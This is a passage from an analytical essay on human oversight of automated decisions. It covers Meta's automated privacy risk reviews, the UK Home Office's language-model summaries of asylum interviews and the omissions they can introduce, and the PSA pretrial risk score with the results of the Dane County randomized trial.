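Meta argues that the old process wasted its experts' time. Protti says they often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. Software can check every product in the same way against the hundreds of changing data protection laws around the world, while a tired reviewer may forget one. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time". She also said that people must still provide checks.

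Early scanning could also catch faults that a reviewer reading a plan would miss. Facebook promised that children using Messenger Kids, its messaging app for under-13s, could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC found that between 2018 and 2019, coding errors let some children into group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. A tool that scanned the code might have caught these errors, which a reviewer could not have seen in the design.

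The former staff quoted by NPR worried mainly about incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger thought automation could streamline reviews, but said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". This objection would apply even if the system made no mistakes, because its decisions depend on answers from people who want to launch.

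A former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition meant higher risks. Another former employee thought the haste was almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, doubts that AI is suited to reviewing product risks at all. Writing for EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that a risk assessment has to consider a product's social setting, the people it affects and its unintended uses. Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing advertisements, and a technical description of that tool would not have revealed the discrimination. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe AI as a tool that replicates patterns, so a model trained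 on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve similar products.

Their claim that AI cannot identify new risks goes too far, since Anthropic's summarizing model flagged a harm that was not on its list. Their point about past approvals is stronger, but it also applies to rules written by people, which reflect the company's tolerance for risk. EPIC's own example shows that automation need not be the cause, because Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. An automated system or an obedient human reviewer applying those guidelines would have approved such a chatbot every time, but an employee can also object that a guideline is wrong. One employee close to the reviews told NPR, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong."

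### Testing the sorting

The process directs human attention to the hard cases, which is sensible if it identifies them correctly. When it wrongly classifies a product as routine, no expert reviews it, and the result is an omission error that the expert had no chance to avoid.

As an invented example, suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and 300 of them involve a serious risk. Reviewers who handle all 30,000 are rushed and catch 70% of the serious cases. If the automated system handles 90% of the reviews, people see 3,000 and, with more time for each, catch 90% of the serious cases that reach them. The example ignores any serious risks that the automated requirements happen to fix.

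| | People review everything | Sorting sends people 90% of serious cases | Sorting sends people 60% of serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases that reach a person | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| Serious cases caught | 210 | 243 | 162 |
| Serious cases missed | 90 | 57 | 138 |

Automation therefore beats the old process only if the sorting sends human reviewers more than about 78% of the serious cases (0.7 / 0.9). Reviewers do better work than before whether the sorting is good or poor, so judging them on the cases they receive would not show which kind of sorting Meta has.

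To find out, Meta could have experts review a random sample of the products that the system treated as routine, without seeing its decision. They would need to examine each product itself, because checking only the questionnaire would miss mistakes in the answers. The sample would also have to be large. The 27,000 automated reviews would include 30 serious cases with the better sorting and 120 with the worse. A sample of 500 would contain no serious cases about 57% of the time with the better sorting and about 11% of the time with the worse. A sample of 2,500 would contain an average of about three serious cases with the better sorting and eleven with the worse, which is usually enough to tell the two apart, but it would nearly double the experts' workload.

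Meta could test the sorting by having staff submit disguised versions of old features that caused harm and counting how many the system sends to a person. It could also compare regions. According to NPR, Meta announced internally that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters. If people there still review features that the system approves elsewhere, each serious problem they find in those features is one the sorting missed.

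Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. It does not appear to have published the size of those audits, their error rate, or the share of reviews it automates. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but gives no figures.

### Job cuts and regulators

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti told staff in a memo that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

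Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that the memo refers to automation, not AI specifically, and that a company that grew so fast may simply have replaced clumsy procedures. That is plausible, but the cuts weaken the argument that automation frees experts for hard cases. In the invented figures, reviewers catch more because they spend more time on each case. If job cuts use up that time and reviewers still catch only 70%, they would find 189 serious cases even with the better sorting, fewer than the 210 that people caught under the old process. Meta has not said publicly how much time reviewers now spend on each hard case.

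The remaining reviewers may also have less power. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a February 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that privacy teams could lose their authority to delay launches. Without that authority, even their review of the hard cases could become a formality.

NPR's report prompted charities, campaigners and experts to write to Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children. The letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally meet the act's "suitable and sufficient" standard. NPR had described reviews of individual product changes and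 did not say whether Meta would automate the assessments the act requires.

Ofcom did not adopt the charities' position. It first said that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions*). Ten days later, Ofcom officials said that platforms could use AI if people remained accountable (Figueiredo, 2025, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*). A signature identifies who is accountable but doesn't show that they examined the product. A European court had already faced this problem in 2023, in a case about a credit score.

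Under a settlement with 29 states that a federal judge approved in August 2026, Meta must limit teenagers' use of its platforms in those states and pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. An independent auditor will evaluate measures such as age checks and night-time limits, but not how Meta sorts its risk reviews. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* explains that the auditor will publish summaries of its findings.

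The FTC order also requires yearly tests of the safeguards and an independent assessment every two years, which cannot rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through a period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. This requirement should cover the automated privacy review, but not the reviews of misinformation or violent content. EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight and suspension of Meta's AI chatbot advertising* asks the FTC to enforce the review duty in another dispute, over advertising and Meta's AI chatbots.

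Meta now disputes the FTC's power over the settlement. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, reports that on November 12 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only the judge's court has jurisdiction over the settlement. If the judge agrees, the FTC may be unable to tighten the review duty on its own.

The first assessment covered the six months to April 2021. If two-year periods have followed without a break since then, the current one began in April 2025, just as Meta was expanding the automated reviews, and will end in April 2027. The assessor would then have 60 days to finish its report.

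## AI summaries of asylum interviews

Unlike Meta's system, which helps decide which products a person examines, the British asylum system has a civil servant decide every claim. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews applicants about what they fear in their own country. The transcript is the main evidence and can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which uses a language model, has condensed it into a short document for the civil servant, much as Anthropic's models condense AI sessions for its staff.

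Under British law, an asylum caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. She then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that they would be persecuted if they went back. Courts expect her to consider everything material. Few people flee with papers that prove their story, so a claim often depends on whether their account in the interview is believable.

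### The 2024 trial

The government tried the tool in two asylum offices, which it chose because they were available. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the summaries for eight weeks from May 2024 and 45 for eight weeks from September, while 15 worked without them in each period. The caseworkers logged their own figures for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office put the saving at 32%, which implies a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

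Technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their work, reviewed every summary before it reached a caseworker. They withdrew 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office did not say how many faults were of each kind or how serious they were.

Caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had passed, so the other results don't show what they would do with a faulty one. Only 26 of the 60 users answered the survey. Even with the specialists' check, about six respondents (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. About 20 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information.

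The Home Office also concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers had checked a sample from each group and approved a similar share, but the department did not publish the sample size. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, put the share of satisfactory decisions at 51% in the year that included the trial. At that rate, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases, so even checking all 429 might not have shown whether the tool made decisions noticeably better or worse.

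The other evidence came from interviews with 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. They may have been wrong about this, since the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also given a good account of how they would judge a fire warning.

AI summaries save money by saving caseworkers time, but appeals against a few bad decisions could cost as much. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved on each claim are worth £11.50. An appeal costs the state about £4,000, according to a newspaper figure cited in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers. On these figures, one extra appeal for about every 350 claims would cancel the saving. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample to judge value for money.

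### An invented interview

Suppose an Iranian man says police arrested him for handing out leaflets. In the transcript, he dates the arrest to February 2021 in his answer to question 31 and to March in his answer to question 74. At question 118, he explains that both times he said "Esfand", an Iranian month that runs from about February 20 to March 20, and that the interpreter translated it in two ways.

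When the interviewer asks how the guards treated him, he doesn't answer. The transcript records a long pause and a request for a break, and then he says he would rather tell a doctor. Later he mentions that he moved to his cousin's flat in another city after his release, and that two men came to the door and asked for him by name.

A model might produce this summary:

> The claimant says police arrested him for distributing leaflets. He gave inconsistent dates for the arrest (February and March 2021). He did not describe any ill-treatment in custody. After his release he lived with a relative in another city before leaving Iran.

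Every sentence in the summary is true, but a caseworker who relied on it would think that the man was vague about the central event, that the guards had not hurt him, and that he had lived safely elsewhere in Iran. She could refuse him in a well-reasoned letter, and the last point alone could be enough, since refugee status depends on being unable to live safely in any part of the country.

The reviewer could also check the summary and still be misled. If she looked up questions 31 and 74, she would find the two dates exactly as reported, but nothing in the summary would direct her to the explanation at question 118. An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because there is no claim to compare with the record, and the model writes the remaining facts into smooth prose that shows no gap. She would discover the omission only by reading the part of the transcript that the summary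 was supposed to save her from reading.

Omissions can also help a weak claim. If the model had written "in early 2021", the summary would have hidden the discrepancy, and the caseworker would never have asked about it, even if the story was invented.

A caseworker who conducted the interview might remember a pause or an explanation that the AI summary left out. In a survey for Tuckett, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. The risk of missing an omission is greater when a claim passes to a colleague or when months go by between the interview and the decision.

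### How models shorten a text

Models tend to drop the details that limit a statement. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested 10 models on scientific texts and compared 4,900 of their summaries with the originals. A typical error would be to turn a result about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B made the conclusions broader than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralized even when asked to be accurate, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

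The study also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, with a plausible range of about 3 to 8. Odds are not percentages, so the errors were not necessarily five times as common. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

Models have improved greatly at most tasks since 2025, but the Home Office's tool may not have improved with them. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, the tool runs on GPT-4o, the model family behind one of the three worst performers. Interviews differ from scientific papers, so the percentages may not carry over, but this type of error would matter a great deal in an interview summary. "Two officers from the local station threatened me" could become "the police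 threatened him", and the difference bears on whether the applicant would be safe in another town.

Interviews also pose problems that scientific papers mostly do not. The barristers advising Open Rights Group cite research in which models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and neglected the middle. In other work they cite, models had trouble with ambiguity, subtext, and cultures that English-language writing rarely covers. The invented applicant's explanation comes late in a long series of questions, his distress shows only in a pause, and his dates depend on a calendar that the interpreter did not explain.

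None of this measures how summaries affect the reader's judgement. The study of scientific texts did not involve readers making decisions, and the Home Office's trial did not include faulty summaries. A direct test would have some caseworkers decide closed claims from the transcript alone, and others decide the same claims from the transcript plus a summary. Some summaries would omit a decisive detail, and the researchers would count how often each group noticed it. The test would also show whether a summary changes how people read the transcript, which matters because the Home Office defends the tool by saying that caseworkers read both.

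### After the rollout

The tool became operational on April 27, 2026. The next day, Home Office minister Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He said the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback on it.

The barristers doubt that summaries can save time under the rule if caseworkers have to go through the whole transcript to confirm them. This slightly overstates the problem, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster, and 49 minutes is enough to read 50 pages. But the trial's figures are equally consistent with caseworkers skipping parts of the transcript. A caseworker who has learned from the summary that the dates are inconsistent may also read the transcript looking for confirmation. Alsherif and Deen point out that nothing obliges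 caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript. A caseworker could obey the minister's rule by reading both documents without comparing them.

In the trial, specialists reviewed every summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), based on a six-month investigation, found that Home Office experts later checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also found a higher error rate in these spot checks than in the trial. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed.

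That is 22%, and with a random sample of that size the true rate would probably lie between 17% and 28%. Chance can't explain the difference from 9%, but stricter marking or a different mix of interviews could. Stricter marking can't be ruled out because the Home Office has not published the form its checkers use. Some summaries may also have failed because of trivial slips. But if the rate held across the system, about 2,200 of every 10,000 summaries would be faulty, and checking 0.3% of summaries would find about seven of them. The other faulty summaries would go to caseworkers with no warning.

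The department probably could not have kept the trial's safeguard. A specialist has to read the transcript to find out whether a summary omits something, and that reading took caseworkers without the tool 72 minutes. Checking every summary this way would take about three times as much time as the tool saves.

The applicant is the person best able to spot an omission. The Iranian applicant, for example, could quickly have pointed out that the summary left out his explanation. But although applicants can correct the record of their interview, they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that one exists. It has defended this in reply to a freedom of information request, saying that the summary is only an additional aid and that the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. The barristers think the secrecy is probably unlawful, although no court has ruled on it.

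Illingworth rebuilt the department's unpublished prompt as best he could, sat an interview himself and ran the prompt 100 times. The summary changed between runs. His prompt may differ from the real one, but if the official tool behaves similarly, whether a detail reaches the caseworker depends partly on chance.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office responded that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations.

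### What the summaries replace

The case against the tool is weaker if the alternative is a tired person skimming 50 pages. Tuckett inspected asylum work in the second half of 2025, before the rollout, and the quality was poor. In the year to October 2025, 54% of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. Another 40% had serious errors although the outcome was probably right, and 6% were probably wrong. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, the Home Office's own reviewers found that 37 lacked enough evidence.

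The inspector traced much of this to pressure. In his survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers put quantity first, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Caseworkers were leaving at 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. Inspectors also found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers so that interviews finished on time, so some transcripts are incomplete before any model summarises them.

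Judges often overturn the refusals that result. The *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*, published by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, records that 39.5% of the 14,117 appeals judges decided in 2025 succeeded. That rate covers only refusals that were appealed, so it can't be applied to all refusals, and some appeals will have succeeded on new evidence.

People also distort what they summarise. In May 2025 Context's news article *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that fewer than half of the caseworkers in the trial said the tool gave them "the correct information". The survey question was about the right *amount* of information, so the article presented a complaint about detail as a complaint about accuracy, and its readers had no way to tell.

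A good summary could improve on what overworked staff do now. The barristers concede that long transcripts are tiring and that a tool that reduced the strain might help people find the relevant facts. If staff aren't given such a tool, they may also turn to unapproved ones. In the inspector's survey, 15% of caseworkers had used AI tools other than the two approved ones, and inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

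But the model's omissions may follow a pattern, which was also the worry about Anthropic's filter. Tired readers miss different things, while a single model that summarises every interview may miss the same kinds of detail each time, such as answers in the middle of a transcript or signs of distress, and so disadvantage the same kinds of applicant. The trial could not rule this out because, as the Home Office acknowledged, it had too few cases to test fully for different outcomes between groups.

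### Links, indexes and other safeguards

An obvious safeguard is to link each statement in a summary to the passage it is based on. The tool's designers left such references out of the trial version to keep it technically simple. Some of the users interviewed said the summary saved them little time because they couldn't see where its information came from. The Home Office said it could reconsider this decision.

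The department's other AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country, and it does give references. Users in its trial said it supplied sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. The department says users must still open the full policy document, but it did not report how often they did. That figure would have been more useful than user satisfaction, because references may make an answer look better supported even if nobody opens them.

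Links help a reader catch invented or garbled statements, but not omissions, because an omitted passage has no statement in the summary to link from. In the hypothetical case, links would have led her to questions 31 and 74, which confirm the inconsistency.

The barristers suggest a tool that indexes the transcript instead of rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, including the hesitations. An index can also miss a passage, but it is less likely to be mistaken for the evidence. The Home Office could also use the links between the summary and the transcript to shade every part of the transcript that the summary does not draw on. The shading would cover Question 118 and a good deal of small talk, but a caseworker can skim the shaded parts much faster than the whole transcript.

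The department set up a feedback inbox for the policy search tool and planned a similar one for the summaries. Such an inbox depends on caseworkers noticing faults, so it will collect visible errors but hardly any omissions. Appeals are a better source of feedback because a lawyer and a judge go back over the evidence. When Tuckett inspected the system, however, the Home Office had been unable to give its asylum offices appeal results since it changed its case software. If a judge found that a caseworker had overlooked an explanation in the transcript, the office responsible would not routinely learn of it.

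AI summaries have also reached the appeal stage. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 appeals, have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot that can summarise the evidence before a hearing. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis, but they may ask it whether a draft ruling has dealt with everything the parties raised. This second use is safer because the chatbot's answer sends the judge back to the evidence. If the chatbot misses an omission, she is no worse off than before, unless she takes its answer as proof that she has overlooked nothing.

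## The pretrial score and the judge

Some American judges have worked for years with an aid much simpler than a language model. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, gives the judge risk scores based on nine facts about the defendant. The formula is public, and researchers have run a randomised trial to test whether the scores improve judges' decisions.

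### Nine facts and a grid

The PSA estimates how likely a defendant is to fail to appear in court, to be arrested for a new offense, and to be arrested for a violent offense before the case ends. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide for courts that use the tool, lists the points for each fact about the defendant.

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
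|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending at the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
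| Hearings missed in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 |
| Hearing missed longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Software adds up each column and converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6.

| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
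| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Four or more points in the last column produce a violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff from adding up the points by hand, because they might make mistakes, and requires the report to show all nine facts beside the three scores. The judge can therefore see every input, unlike a reviewer who has only a session summary.

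Each court system draws up its own grid that turns the scores into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the grid that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during the trial. It recommended cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out, if either score was 5 or higher or if there was a violence flag. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying anything.

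### Scoring one defendant

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court hearing last year.

For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. That makes 4 points and a score of 4. For a new arrest, he gets 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing, which makes 7 points and a score of 5. He gets only 2 points for a new violent arrest, so he is not flagged.

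Dane County's grid recommends cash bail because his score is 5. One point fewer would lower the score to 4, so a change in any of the four facts would reverse the recommendation. If he were 23, he would have 5 points and a score of 4. Removing only the conviction or only the missed hearing would leave him with 6 points, which is also a score of 4. Without the pending charge, his score would be 3.

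He might not have to pay if he had the same scores in another city. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places him in the fourth of five risk levels, for which it recommends release with intensive supervision. Local officials decide how much risk, as estimated by the formula, is too much.

### What a coefficient leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, report that the PSA's coefficients, or the weights it gives to each fact, seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. The developers apparently rounded the results to whole numbers. A missed hearing adds one point to the new-arrest total whether the defendant is 21 or 60, and whatever else he has done.

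Very different people can therefore end up in the same cell of the grid. Suppose a 45-year-old man has a felony conviction for a violent robbery, a prison sentence, a pending charge and a hearing he missed ten years ago. He gets 3 points for failure to appear, 7 for a new arrest and 3 for a new violent arrest. His two scores are then the same as the 21-year-old shoplifter's, and neither man is flagged. A judge would surely want to ask the two men different questions, but the grid gives her the same recommendation for both.

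The score also doesn't account for why a defendant missed a hearing. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may not use anything the defendant tells them when scoring. A missed hearing counts even if he was in hospital or no record shows that the summons reached him. If he had two cases listed for the same morning and missed both, staff count two failures, which would raise this defendant's failure-to-appear score from 4 to 5. The manual does let staff tell the judge about the hospital stay, but only as a remark alongside the score.

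The rules exclude excuses because staff can't verify most of them in the hours before a hearing, and a defendant with a good lawyer would probably have better ones. Excluding them makes the score harder to manipulate and gives everyone with the same record the same score.

The weights also describe groups. An infographic from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research gives a success rate of 85% for a new-arrest score of 2, meaning that about 85 out of 100 people with that score had no new arrest. A judge can't tell from the score whether the man in front of her is one of the other 15. The two points for youth reflect what tends to happen to people under 23, and a cautious 21-year-old gets them too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones in American data, so an age factor can affect racial groups differently even though the formula leaves out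 race. They also cite evidence that tools can overestimate the risk women pose if they leave out gender.

The PSA predicts arrests, which are a substitute for what the court wants to know and depend partly on where police patrol. In the new-arrest column, a pending charge adds the most points, more than a felony and a misdemeanour conviction together, even though the charge has not been proved.

### The case for the formula

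Defenders of such formulas can point to seventy years of research. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The clinicians did clearly better in at most one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority.

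This result surprises people because experts often have information that the formula doesn't use. But experts weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next and are swayed by vivid details that predict nothing. The formula applies the same weights every time, and that consistency is a large advantage.

Judges without a score don't necessarily weigh the whole person either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a simple rule using only two factors best fitted the choices of three quarters of the participants. In an older study, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a judge would otherwise decide on two factors, a score based on nine published factors looks better.

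*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is probably the best-known evidence from real bail decisions. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. The judges had released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole risk range, rather than mainly the riskiest. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their lapses.

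Meehl allowed for one kind of exception to following a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should override the formula. The hospital stay that the PSA ignores is this kind of exception. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and whether judges identify the right ones has to be measured.

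None of this shows that the PSA itself is a good formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Given one defendant who would miss court or be arrested again and one who wouldn't, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is useful, but a judge may still know better in many cases.

### The Dane County trial

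Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, Dane County officials and researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in a randomized experiment. At a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner (the judicial officer who decides on bail there) and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and the grid's recommendation. At the other hearings they received neither, although the commissioner sometimes saw part of the criminal record behind the scores.

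In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, all from hearings before one judge. The table uses the counts in their 2024 preprint.

| Judge's decision and grid's recommendation | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
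| Judge signature bond, grid cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, grid signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%, a real but small effect equal to about one hearing in eighteen. The judge set cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases with or without the score, so the score affected which defendants got cash bail more than it affected how many did. The grid would have required cash bail in more than a third of cases.

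*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final summary of the trial, reports results for people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the shoplifter. The share who received a signature bond was 58% without the score and 45% with it. Most of the difference came from people who had to find up to $500 instead. That could matter a great deal to a man of 21 without savings.

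The score made no measurable difference to the other outcomes. Before their case ended, 28% of defendants in the group with the score and 27% in the group without it had at least one new offence recorded. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness. They suspect two causes. In Dane County, people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well. Bail also seemed to change hardly anybody's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under a stricter one.

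The score may rank people better elsewhere. In Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), each step up in the new-arrest score went with a similar rise in new offences, except perhaps for small deviations in the middle of the scale.

Commissioners in Dane County continued to discount the grid's harsher recommendations. The grid recommended cash bail above $2,500 in 29% of the about 8,100 cases in Dane County Community Justice Council's *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021), but commissioners set bail that high in 6%. The county's web page still associates the PSA, "in combination with other pretrial improvements", with better outcomes such as more releases. That could be true of places that changed several things at once, but the county's own trial found no benefit from the score.

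### Counting mistakes that nobody sees

If bail deters almost nobody, crime rates are a poor measure of how well a judge decides. A better measure is how often she misjudges a person, either by setting cash bail for somebody who would have behaved without it or by releasing somebody who then misbehaves. A court can see how people behave before trial only if it releases them. If she sets cash bail and a man stays in jail, nobody can know whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study of judges and scores.

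Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around part of this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750, of whom 150 misbehave and 600 don't. With the score, she also releases 750, of whom 140 misbehave and 610 don't. Because the defendants were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people, N, who would behave if released. She wrongly demanded cash from N − 600 of them without the score and N − 610 with it. Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when we subtract, leaving 10 fewer wrong demands for cash with the score. She also made 10 fewer wrong releases, so she made 20 fewer mistakes in total.

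In the real data, the researchers detected no reduction in the judge's mistakes when the score was available. The judge's error rate was essentially the same with the score as without it.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder because no court let the score decide. The researchers could only calculate the range in which the difference must lie. In 357 cases, the judge released somebody for whom the grid recommended cash, and the court could see how that person behaved. How people would have behaved is unknown only in the other 159 disagreements, in which the judge demanded cash and the grid did not. The range was narrow enough to show that the score alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who didn't need it.

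That comparison treats an unnecessary demand for cash and a harmful release as equally bad. Someone who thinks a harmful release is much worse would be less troubled by a harsh grid. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place. It too did worse than the judge, but models have improved a great deal since then.

### Judges who override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm and the rest did worse, with most of those who did worse choosing no better than at random.

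Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the researchers tried to find out why some judges beat the algorithm. The researchers collected details from the case files that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted very little. In Meehl's terms, the judges who beat the algorithm recognised real broken legs. This explanation is tentative because the study included only 62 judges.

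A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. The state has since used a version of the PSA that reports levels such as low, moderate and high, according to Stanford Law School (2019). In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases. The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people they released, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new offences rose a little.

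Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia, where judges saw a risk score at sentencing, and again its influence declined over the years. The judges were more lenient than the score suggested with some groups, including young defendants, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than it suggested. One of the experiments on teachers' files found a similar selective use of predictions.

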